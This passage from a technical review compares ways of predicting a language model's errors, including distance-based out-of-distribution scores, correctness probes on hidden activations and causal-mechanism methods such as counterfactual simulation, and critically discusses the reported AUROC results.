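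The evidence for this interpretation isn't conclusive either. The measured average came from a few thousand commonsense questions, which are a poor sample of the text a language model trains on. The comparison also covers only one model and one set of questions, and Liu and colleagues didn't test whether their scores detect unfamiliar text. A better test would compare obscure questions the model answers correctly with everyday questions it gets wrong. A score for unfamiliarity should flag the obscure questions, and a score for indecision should flag the everyday ones.

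Perplexity also depends on the model's confidence, but it hardly distinguishes between high probabilities. If the scores measure indecision, this may be why they beat perplexity. Raising a token's probability from 0.999 to 0.99999 changes its log probability by only 0.001. If the rest of the probability belongs to the runner-up, the log ratio in fDBD rises from 6.9 to 11.5. Averaging the difference between the two highest logits would show how much the geometry adds, but Liu and colleagues don't report that baseline.

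A model can also be uncertain about each word of a summary without being close to an error, because several wordings may be equally good. Hofmann and colleagues say this is why perplexity is worse at detecting unfamiliar text in summarization than in translation, where the source sentence leaves less choice of wording.

Liu and colleagues mention that their scores can lose their advantage on TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long. This is weak evidence that the scores don't detect unfamiliarity. A detector of unfamiliarity might do especially well on trivia, since many errors there presumably come from facts the model barely learned, but the scores may lose their advantage because probabilities are a better guide for short answers.

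### Distance from the fine-tuning data

Earlier work did measure how far a text was from reference data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied a model fine-tuned (trained further) to summarise BBC news articles. The reference data were 10,000 of the articles used for fine-tuning, so "familiar" was easy to define.

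They averaged the features of all tokens in a document and computed the Mahalanobis distance from the BBC articles. They then subtracted the distance from a broad collection of web pages:

$$\text{RMD}(x) = D_{\text{BBC}}(x) - D_{\text{web}}(x).$$

A document that is unusual in every respect is far from both collections, so the difference between the two distances is meant to show whether it is unlike BBC news in particular. A second version did the same for the summaries, using human-written summaries as the BBC reference and the model's own summaries as the web reference. Neither version used quality labels for the model's summaries.

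People then rated 100 summaries from each of four sources: the BBC; CNN and the Daily Mail; Reddit stories; and casual dialogues. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and these ratings, with signs chosen so that higher is better. A correlation of 0 is no better than chance, and 0.2 means the score orders about 60% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties.

| Score | BBC only | All four sources |
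|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance of the document | 0.015 | 0.336 |
| Relative distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and summary distance together | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Among BBC articles, the distances barely predicted which summaries were bad. They did well on the mixture because the model wrote worse summaries for the other sources, especially Reddit and the dialogues. On some CNN articles, for example, the whole summary was "All images are copyrighted". The detector in the ten-input example benefited in the same way. Perplexity had the opposite weakness, with a correlation of only 0.068 on the dialogues, so the two scores worked well together.

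A translation model in the same work shows that the outlier label can be misleading. Ren and colleagues counted legal texts as OOD because they came from a different collection. The relative distance of the source text detected them with an AUROC of only 0.389, so legal sentences tended to look more familiar than held-out in-distribution sentences. The model also translated the legal texts better than those from any other source, so a detector meant to catch bad translations should accept them.

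Averaging the tokens can also hide what is unusual about a text. Hofmann and colleagues give an example where each familiar text has one token at $(1, 1)$ and one at $(-1, -1)$, while each unfamiliar text has tokens at $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Both averages are $(0, 0)$, so no distance between averages can tell the texts apart. Their method learns which tokens to emphasise. With the same kind of summarization model and a threshold that accepted 95% of BBC articles, it accepted 5% of the unfamiliar documents, compared with 28% for the next-best method. The reference articles again had no correctness labels. Hofmann and colleagues treat hallucination detection as a separate problem and don't test whether their score identifies bad summaries.

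### Distance from correct answers

General-purpose models have no obvious equivalent of the BBC articles. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, by Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), lists the Mahalanobis distance among the methods that need no training. The original formula needs none, but recent versions that work on general-purpose models use correctness labels to build the reference data.

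Vazhentsev and colleagues tested both kinds of score on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using a measure that is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for always rejecting the worst answers first. The usual distance, which averages the features over the whole answer as in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024), scored near or below zero on most datasets. It scored higher on grade-school mathematics, but the plain probability of the answer did better there too.

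They then computed a distance for each token before averaging, and kept only tokens from answers that were correct or agreed well enough with a reference answer. They also ran the token-level method without this filter, which shows directly what the labels contribute. Filtering helped consistently, and it added 0.2 to 0.3 on medical questions and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

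Their full method uses labels a second time. It computes the distance at every layer and trains a linear regression on these distances to predict the quality of the answer. The best versions also include the answer's probability. The table gives results for Llama, with the relative distance as the starting point:

| Test | Answer probability | Trained distances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 |
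| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 |

The gain on MMLU is impressive, but the trained distances did worse than the answer's probability on the other three tests, and adding them to the probability made the result worse on CoQA. The method's performance also depends on which datasets supply its training labels. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on the other datasets and tested it on TruthfulQA, the combined score fell from 0.353 to 0.122, well below the 0.277 for probability alone. In the same kind of test on MMLU, it fell only to 0.681. A different way of combining the two scores had the best average rank in these transfer tests.

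In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) redefine the familiar group altogether. It consists of questions for which at least 18 of 20 sampled answers agree well enough with a reference answer. They don't use the model's features, only scores such as how much the sampled answers differ. For a new question with score $t$, they calculate how unusual it would be in a reference group $C$ of such questions:

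$$q = \frac{1+\text{number of questions in } C \text{ with a score of at least } t}{1+|C|}.$$

With 99 reference questions, four of which score at least $t$, $q$ is 0.05. The method combines the values of $q$ from several scores and flags the question if they are low enough. The statistics come from OOD detection, but the procedure tests whether a question looks like those the model answers correctly, so it would not flag an obscure question with consistent answers.

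Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, avoid human labelling by asking another language model to write both true and false answers. They feed these answers to the model under test and compare the features of a new answer with both groups:

$$\delta(z) = D_{\text{false}}(z) - D_{\text{true}}(z).$$

A high $\delta$ means the answer is closer to the true ones (the paper's description reverses this). The labels record what the other model was told to write, and a checking step removes poor examples.

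On a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the distance-based scores had an AUROC of 0.802 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.731 for perplexity. On CoQA, their AUROC was only 0.579, compared with 0.698 for perplexity. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer gave 0.818 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.732 for the distance-based scores, but self-evaluation did well on only this one of the four tests. Using both true and false answers improved the AUROC by 11.7% over using only true ones, which is the version closest to an ordinary OOD detector.

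The two-group score is really a classifier trained on labelled examples. Ren and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their own score. If both groups have the same covariance $\Sigma$, the squared terms cancel and

$$\delta(z) = 2(\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}})^\top \Sigma^{-1} z + \text{constant}.$$

This is a linear probe for correctness, because it is a linear function of the features with a direction set by the difference between true and false answers. If the two groups have different covariances, the boundary is curved, but the score still depends on the labels. An answer far from both groups, and so very unfamiliar, can still get a $\delta$ near zero.

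## Probes trained on a language model's right and wrong answers

A researcher who has answers labelled right or wrong can train a probe to predict correctness from the model's internal representations, instead of measuring distances. These correctness probes often do well on questions like the ones they were trained on. It is less clear how well they do on unfamiliar questions, or how much they improve on predictions made from the model's output alone.

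### How to build a correctness probe

The researcher runs the model on thousands of questions with known answers, saves the activations at one layer and one position (such as the last token of the question), and marks each answer right or wrong. The simplest probe then needs only the average activations for the two groups, $\mu_{\text{true}}$ and $\mu_{\text{false}}$. With $w = \mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}$ and $\mu$ halfway between the averages, a new activation $h$ gets the score

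$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

A higher probe score predicts a right answer. Suppose the averages on two features are (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The difference between them is $w = (2, 0)$. An activation at (2.5, 9) scores 0.5, its distance past the midpoint between the averages in the direction of $w$, so the probe predicts a right answer. An OOD detector would flag the same activation because it lies far from both groups.

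Logistic regression is the other common choice. It estimates the chance that an answer is right as

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v^\top h+b)}}$$

and picks the weights $v$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_{\text{right}} \log p(h) \;-\; \sum_{\text{wrong}} \log\big(1-p(h)\big) \;+\; \lambda \lVert v\rVert^2.$$

The first two terms are small when the probe assigns a high probability of correctness to right answers and a low one to wrong answers. The last term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. The researcher then measures the probe's AUROC on held-out questions, preferably including some from a different dataset.

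### Predicting success before the answer begins

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read the activations after the last token of the question, before the model wrote anything. They studied six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a difference-of-means probe on TriviaQA and tested it on TriviaQA and five other datasets, which included simple sums and GSM8K's word problems.

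They compared the probe with two alternatives. For the first, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100%. The second was a text-only classifier that predicted success from a numerical summary of the question, without using the model's activations. The table gives the AUROCs for two of the models.

| Test questions | Llama 70B: probe | Text only | Stated confidence | Qwen 7B: probe | Text only | Stated confidence |
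|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.643 |
| Birth years | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 | 0.800 | 0.723 | 0.637 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 | 0.842 | 0.708 | 0.758 |
| Simple sums | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 | 0.837 | 0.400 | 0.517 |
| Olympic medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 | 0.586 | 0.622 | 0.531 |
| GSM8K | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.601 | 0.584 | 0.513 |

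On TriviaQA, the text-only classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. On birth years, cities, sums and medals, the probe had the highest AUROC in 22 of 24 comparisons. The exceptions, both in the table, were Llama's stated confidence on sums and the text-only classifier for Qwen on medals. Training the probe on about 160 labeled examples gave good results, and training it on 2,560 did as well as using the full 48,540.

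On GSM8K, the probe's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60 for all six models. Probes trained on GSM8K did reasonably well, so the activations contain information about these errors, but the direction learned from trivia doesn't capture it. The models solved 11% to 44% of the problems, far fewer than models usually solve when they write out their working, so the result may not apply to models that reason at length.

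Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", mostly to questions with very low probe scores, which suggests that the direction tracks something like confidence. Among Mistral 7B's answers about birth years, the highest-scoring correct ones were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring errors gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. All three are famous, so the probe may partly measure how well known a person is. To that extent, its score predicts correctness only as long as the model is more accurate about famous people.

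### Longer reasoning

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained logistic-regression probes on mathematics and programming problems, again using activations recorded before the model answered. One of their models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, has three settings for how long it reasons. They sampled five answers to each mathematics problem and tried to predict whether the most common one would be right.

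| Reasoning | Accuracy | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Words of the question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

As reasoning increased, the model became more accurate, but the linear probe's AUROC fell. At the highest setting, a small neural network recovered most of the drop. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the information is still there but harder to read with a linear probe.

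The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The AUROCs are averages over three tests, and one of these, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. The model got two of them wrong at the highest setting. When Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted the share of attempts that would succeed on another set of problems, the non-linear probe had a rank correlation of 0.11, worse than the linear probe's 0.40. Another possible explanation for the linear probe's decline is that a longer chain of reasoning leaves more of the outcome undecided when the probe reads the activations.

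### Unfamiliar questions

A warning is most useful on questions unlike those in the probe's training set. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained a probe on each of seven datasets and tested it on the others. Probes transferred well among three sets of factual questions, including TriviaQA, but mostly failed to transfer between these and biology or mathematics. Training on six datasets gave poor results on the seventh. But a single probe trained on all seven did almost as well as seven separate ones, so one probe can cover many subjects if it is trained on labelled examples from each.

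Azizian and colleagues explain the failures to transfer by the angles between the probes' directions. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which they call nearly orthogonal. That description is too strong, because two random directions in the model's 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The angles still help explain the results, because pairs of probes with more similar directions transferred better (a correlation of 0.59).

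A probe may fail on new inputs because it learned the wrong direction or because the model's representations no longer contain the information it needs. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes on the altered statements to separate the two possibilities. They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the statements were to the model.

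On simple statements in their original form, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as the statements became less familiar, even though the probes had trained on statements altered in the same way. The decline also appeared on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. This limits the probes' use as a warning on unusual inputs, because no choice of training data can restore information that the activations have lost. However, Haller and colleagues tested whether the activations separate true statements from false ones, not whether they predict the model's own mistakes. Heavy typos may also remove information from the text itself.

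The choice of features affects transfer too. *TriLens* (2026) converts the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next token and gives the probe a measure of how spread out they are. On datasets it wasn't trained on, this probe averaged an AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.678 for SAPLMA, an older probe that reads the raw activations. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) also found that structured features hold up better under shift. Transfer can also depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain statements were nearly perfect from the fourth layer on, but between layers 4 and 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

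### Shortcuts

A probe can also do well by detecting what kind of question the model was given. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case in RAGTruth, a collection of model answers on three tasks that people checked for unsupported claims. Llama 2 7B made such claims in 86% of its answers when turning structured data into prose, but in about half of its answers on the other two tasks.

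On this collection, a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.712, slightly higher than SAPLMA's 0.704. A linear probe reached 0.795, but its AUROC dropped to 0.514 when Dubanowska and colleagues tested it on a different set of questions.

Another shortcut comes from showing the model answers that it didn't write. According to *PARALLAX* (2026), this practice inflated AUROCs by up to 0.43, and most detectors fell to near chance without it. Two supervised probes still reached an AUROC of 0.91 on one dataset, but no method exceeded 0.57 on RAGTruth.

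A probe can appear to predict errors when it only detects unfamiliar topics. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes tests that mix easy questions with questions about events after the model's training ended. A probe can do well on these tests by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The remedy is to add obscure older questions, which the model often gets wrong even though its training data probably covered them. The paper also compares each probe with a classifier given only features of the question, such as its subject and length. If a probe on the hidden states (another name for the activations) does no better than this classifier, it may be detecting only properties of the question.

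In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the probe from learning shortcuts by changing its labels. They appended "True" or "False" to each of the model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether that word was the right verdict.

| Model's answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | Agrees |
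| Right | False | Disagrees |
| Wrong | True | Disagrees |
| Wrong | False | Agrees |

With equal numbers in each row, neither the answer's length nor the appended word predicts the label by itself. Probes trained this way on TriviaQA had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on one new set of questions and 0.57 to 0.68 on another. They beat conventional probes in five of these six tests, but on TriviaQA itself the conventional probes were better for two of the three models.

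The design doesn't remove the shortcut completely, because a non-linear probe can combine length with the appended word. Suppose 80% of right answers are short and 80% of wrong ones are long. A probe that predicts "agrees" for short answers followed by "True" and long answers followed by "False" gets 80% of the labels right without any information about truth. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and also point out that their probes and the conventional ones read different tokens, so the labels may not be the reason for the better transfer. Both new test sets contain factual questions, the kind on which Azizian and colleagues found transfer easiest.

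Comparing two answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as an explanation for a probe's success. Kirin (2026) made this comparison in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using a small model that runs its layers four times for each token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, using only attempts in which the model hadn't yet stated an answer. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. On a second set of puzzles, though, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe.

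Each of 73 pairs contained one right and one wrong attempt at the same puzzle, and the probe gave the right attempt a higher score in 74% of them. With so few pairs, the true figure could plausibly be from about 64% to 84%, but it is probably above chance. A separate language model that read the same 48 tokens as text did about as well, so the text also contained much of the information.

### How much do hidden states add?

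Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, set a harder test than most. They gave a classifier all the information they could collect without reading hidden states: the question, the answer and its format, the token probabilities, and the agreement among six responses to the same question. Then they added a hidden-state probe's score and measured the gain,

$$\Delta_H = \mathrm{AUROC}(S^*+H)-\mathrm{AUROC}(S^*),$$

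where $S^*$ is the combined baseline and $H$ the hidden states.

Both tasks concerned computer security. One was multiple choice. In the other, open recall, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its catalogue identifier. An answer counted as wrong only if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong technique counted as right.

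| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, open recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama 8B, open recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama 8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The gains are small given how well the hidden states do alone, and they depend on how complete the baseline is. Llama usually explained its choice, and its multiple-choice gain was 0.060 until Li and colleagues added the full text of the explanation to the baseline.

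On open recall, the baseline AUROC is already 0.989, so even a perfect detector could add only 0.011. A classifier given only Qwen's identifiers had an AUROC of 0.98, probably because the same real and invented identifiers recur in the training and test sets and the classifier can memorise them.

The two tasks look more alike if we measure the gain as a share of the remaining ranking errors. For Llama, hidden states removed about 14% of these errors on open recall $(0.0040/0.0288)$ and 17% on multiple choice $(0.0387/0.2311)$. For Qwen, the figures are 14% and 16%. Llama's gain was therefore smaller on open recall (0.004, compared with 0.039) mostly because there were fewer errors left to remove.

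In another experiment, closer to the case of unfamiliar inputs, Li and colleagues divided the identifiers into five groups and tested on each group after training on the others, which also required redefining the labels. For Qwen, the baseline's AUROC was 0.809, that of hidden states alone was 0.832, and that of the two together was 0.838, a gain of 0.029. Memorised identifiers helped less than before, and the hidden states added more. However, the baseline was a little weak. Its AUROC may have been more than 0.02 below that of the generation signals alone, so some of the gain may come from making up for this weakness.

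### When a small gain is enough

The combined baseline needs six responses to every question. On multiple choice, hidden states from a single response ranked errors slightly better than the baseline did for both models. A developer who can read the activations might therefore get similar warnings with about a sixth of the compute for generation.

Li and colleagues also removed the generation and sampling signals from the baseline. Qwen's multiple-choice AUROC then fell to 0.568, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.825, a gain of about 0.26. But this comparison overstates the benefit of probes because it removes token probabilities, which a single response already provides, along with the extra responses. A better test of whether probes save computation would compare hidden states with all the other signals available from one response.

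Early warning is a stronger argument, because there is no output to examine before the model starts to answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose among five combinations of model and reasoning setting. For each question $x$, their system picks the option $i$ with the largest

$$\hat p_i(x)-\lambda \hat c_i,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the predicted chance of success, $\hat c_i$ the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ the importance of cost. Suppose $\lambda = 0.2$, and a cheap model costs 0.1 and an expensive one 1. If their chances of success are 0.85 and 0.95, the cheap model wins by 0.83 to 0.75. On a harder question, with chances of 0.40 and 0.90, the expensive one wins by 0.70 to 0.38.

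On the MATH collection of competition problems, this system matched the 92% accuracy of the best single option at about 70% lower cost. Lugoloobi and colleagues had trained the probes on problems of the same kind and didn't test them across subjects, for example from mathematics to programming.

An early probe can lose its advantage once the model has finished answering. In Kirin's tests, the probe added no measurable improvement to a baseline that included the agreement among several finished answers. It could still be worth using if it warned early enough to avoid generating those answers.

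### What a good probe proves

A high AUROC on held-out questions shows that the activations contain information about failures on questions of that kind. The information may only be that the question is hard. A probe can predict errors from difficulty alone, but it may then fail on questions that are hard for different reasons.

A successful probe doesn't show that an OOD detector would find the same information. Balachandran proved that, without labels, the Mahalanobis distance can't identify the direction that predicts errors. It also can't distinguish the end of that direction associated with wrong answers from the end associated with right ones. If its reference point lies halfway between the averages for right and wrong answers, moving two units from that point towards either average raises the distance by the same amount. Unsupervised scores can still rank errors, as those borrowed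 from image detectors do, but a probe's success isn't evidence that they will.

A probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Kirin tried to improve the model's answers by pushing its activations along directions taken from probes, but this did not work. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that pushing along a learned correctness direction did change how often a model answered correctly, while random and perpendicular directions had no significant effect. It judged answers by the keywords they shared with reference answers, so part of the change could be in wording. It is therefore unclear whether these directions help produce right answers or only accompany them. The difference could matter for unfamiliar inputs, where a feature that helps produce the answer may predict errors more reliably than one that only accompanied right answers in the training data.

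## Checking for the computation that normally gives right answers

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features a model uses to work out its answer give more dependable warnings on unfamiliar inputs. They looked for the internal steps behind Llama-3-8B-Instruct's right answers on familiar inputs. On a new input, they predicted a wrong answer if those steps seemed to be missing.

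### The price-range task as a causal model

One of their five tasks, PriceTag, asks whether an item's price falls within a range. For example, does an item priced at 7 dollars cost between 4 and 10 dollars? The answer takes two comparisons. If $l$ and $u$ are the limits and $q$ is the price, then

$$P = [\,l < q\,], \qquad Q = [\,q < u\,], \qquad \text{answer} = P \text{ and } Q,$$

where each bracket is either true or false. These equations are a small causal model of the task. The prompt determines the two checks, and the checks alone determine the answer. The currency sign and the wording play no part, so a language model that solves the task this way should cope with changes to either.

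Huang and colleagues took this causal model from earlier research on how language models solve the task. But Llama could reach the same answers in another way, so they had to test whether its activations contain anything that behaves like $P$ and $Q$.

### Locating a check by swapping activations

Suppose Llama correctly answers "no" when the price is 12 dollars and the range is 4 to 10, and "yes" when the price is 7 dollars and the range is 3 to 9. Both prompts pass the lower check, but only the 7-dollar prompt passes the upper check. Researchers can run Llama on the 12-dollar prompt, replace part of its activations with the same part from the 7-dollar prompt, and let it finish. If that part holds the result of the upper check, both checks are now true and Llama should answer "yes", which is wrong for 12 dollars but is what the causal model predicts after the swap.

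The hard part is finding which activations to swap. Huang and colleagues used a method called distributed alignment search, which looks for a set of directions at a chosen layer and token. If the columns of $R$ are those directions (at right angles and of length 1), the swap is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + RR^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

Here $h_{\text{base}}$ comes from the 12-dollar prompt and $h_{\text{source}}$ from the 7-dollar prompt. The swap changes $h_{\text{base}}$ only along the chosen directions. Training adjusts $R$, but not the language model, so that the answers after swaps match the causal model's predictions as often as possible.

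For each task, they trained on 10,000 pairs of prompts that Llama had answered correctly. In PriceTag, they located the lower check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper check in layers 11 and 12, both at the whole-number part of the item's price. Interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy, is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Suppose the prompts use a lira sign instead of a dollar sign, a change that lowered Llama's accuracy from 96% to 91%. Llama answers "yes" to a prompt about an item priced at 7 lira and a range of 4 to 10 lira.

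*Counterfactual simulation* tests whether the activations behind this answer still do their usual job. It copies the upper check from the lira prompt into old dollar prompts that Llama answered correctly, such as the one about 12 dollars. If Llama reached its "yes" through the usual check, the copy should turn the "no" about 12 dollars into a "yes". With $k$ dollar prompts, the score is the share that come out as the causal model predicts:

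$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i = y_i^{*}\big],$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the answer to dollar prompt $i$ after the swap and $y_i^{*}$ is the predicted one. If 15 of 16 prompts behave as predicted, the score is 0.94 and the lira answer looks trustworthy. If only 9 do, the score is 0.56 and the answer is suspect. Using many prompts averages out the peculiarities of each one. For PriceTag, the method tests the lower check in the same way.

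*Value probing* needs no extra runs. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the value of a check from the located directions, using only prompts that Llama had answered correctly. For a new prompt, the score is the probability of whichever value $v$ the classifier finds more likely:

$$s(x) = \max_v \, p\big(v \mid R^\top h(x)\big).$$

A value probe's confidence is in effect the maximum softmax probability for an intermediate step instead of the final answer. A probability of 0.98 that the upper check is true suggests a normal computation, and 0.55 suggests an abnormal one. Unlike an ordinary correctness probe, a value probe doesn't need wrong answers in its training data.

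Huang and colleagues expected low scores both for activations that fall between two values and for activations far from all the training examples. The second expectation is doubtful, because a linear classifier usually becomes more confident the further an input is from its boundary. A value probe could therefore give a distant activation a high score, just as softmax gives high confidence to the remote input at $x = 6$ in the example of two classes on a line.

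### Five tasks and ten shifts

For each task, Huang and colleagues chose two shifts that left the required computation unchanged. They call the shifted inputs OOD because they differ from the examples used to locate the mechanism. The inputs may not be OOD relative to Llama's training data, which may well have included prices in lira.

| Task | What the model should do | Step they located | One of the two shifts |
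|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Say whether a price is in a range | The two checks | Lira sign |
| IOI | Give the name that a sentence doesn't repeat | Position of a name | Names of Chinese poets |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | The country | Worked examples all from Suriname |
| MMLU | Choose an exam answer | Position of the chosen option | Extra option stating that A is correct |
| UnlearnHP | Follow an instruction to feign ignorance of Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Longer passages from the books |

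The baselines were ordinary correctness probes and the model's confidence in its output tokens. The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether answers are right or wrong under these five shifts. For confidence, it gives the best of four versions, which favors this baseline because nobody would know in advance which version to use.

| Shift | Confidence | Probe on last prompt token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
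|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Extra exam option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts. Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 13.84% over earlier baselines. Their individual results imply that this means percentage points of AUROC, from about 0.72 to about 0.86. Averaging over all tasks and shifts also makes it easier to see where the gain comes from:

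| Method | Familiar inputs | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first tokens | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Correctness probe, last prompt token | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Correctness probe, located activations | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Value probing | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.90 | about 0.86 |

An ordinary probe did nearly as well as counterfactual simulation on familiar inputs. Under shift, the probe lost 17 points when it read the last prompt token and 12 when it read the located activations. Reading the located activations therefore helped, and simulating the computation helped by about the same amount again. Value probing lost little under shift, but it started low and on average was only slightly better than confidence.

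A developer who picked the best baseline for each shift would average an AUROC of about 0.80, which would cut counterfactual simulation's lead to about six points. But that choice is hard because a baseline's performance can vary widely between shifts. Confidence in the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.93 on longer Harry Potter passages but 0.49 when the researchers rephrased the prompt.

The RAVEL results also show that counterfactual simulation was more robust than confidence to a stronger shift. Each prompt gave two example cities from a single country before asking about a city in another country. When the examples came from Vietnam, Llama was 89% accurate, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation both had an AUROC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy was 72%, and the AUROC fell to 0.74 for confidence but stayed at 0.93 for counterfactual simulation.

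### What the method requires

The method needs a causal model of the task, and for PriceTag that model is a program that gives the right answer. Anyone who has it can check Llama's answer directly instead of predicting whether it is wrong. The same is true of finding the name that a sentence doesn't repeat, a task where counterfactual simulation was almost perfect. These tasks are good tests of the idea, but a warning is least useful for them because the answers are so easy to check.

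Exam questions are closer to a real use, since no single formula can answer questions in both law and algebra. The causal model for MMLU covers only how the language model turns its choice into a letter. Swapping the position of the chosen option can show how stable the choice is, but a wrong choice can also be stable. On familiar exam questions, counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 for confidence.

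The method also needs about a thousand answers already marked correct, and a task whose outputs a program can mark as right or wrong. Huang and colleagues discarded outputs they couldn't classify. In principle, using the located steps requires no wrong answers, but the researchers chose the layers that gave the best AUROC on familiar inputs, and calculating AUROC requires some.

Counterfactual simulation also takes more computation, because it generates $k$ more answers for each prediction. So Huang and colleagues didn't run it on a 70-billion-parameter model.

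### The same predictors on code

A causal model can be much simpler than PriceTag's. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two language models write programs and then judge, with a single "yes" or "no", whether each program was correct. This verdict was the only variable in their causal model, so they needed no theory of how a language model checks code. They located the verdict in six directions and tried to predict whether the verdict was right. The distribution shift was a change of programming language among Python, C++ and Java.

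| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the verdict | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Correctness probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

On Qwen3-Coder, both causal predictors held up better than the probe when the language changed. Value probing beat the best non-causal method by a statistically significant 0.042 on average. It also matched counterfactual simulation without the 16 extra runs per program, so the located directions seem to matter more than the simulation here. Randomly chosen sets of six directions did much worse, at 0.48 to 0.61.

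On gpt-oss, neither causal predictor was significantly ahead. The advantage also disappeared on Qwen3-Coder when the researchers trained the predictors on algorithmic puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries. All the trained predictors, causal or not, then had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.49, below the 0.55 for plain confidence.

Even on Qwen3-Coder, the predictors succeeded mostly by identifying which problems are hard to judge. When Campos and colleagues compared right and wrong verdicts on programs for the same problem, all the trained predictors had an AUROC of about 0.62 in a new language. A developer could use the scores to decide which problems need proper testing, but the scores would be a poor way to choose between two programs for the same problem.

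### Attention patterns that predict a rule

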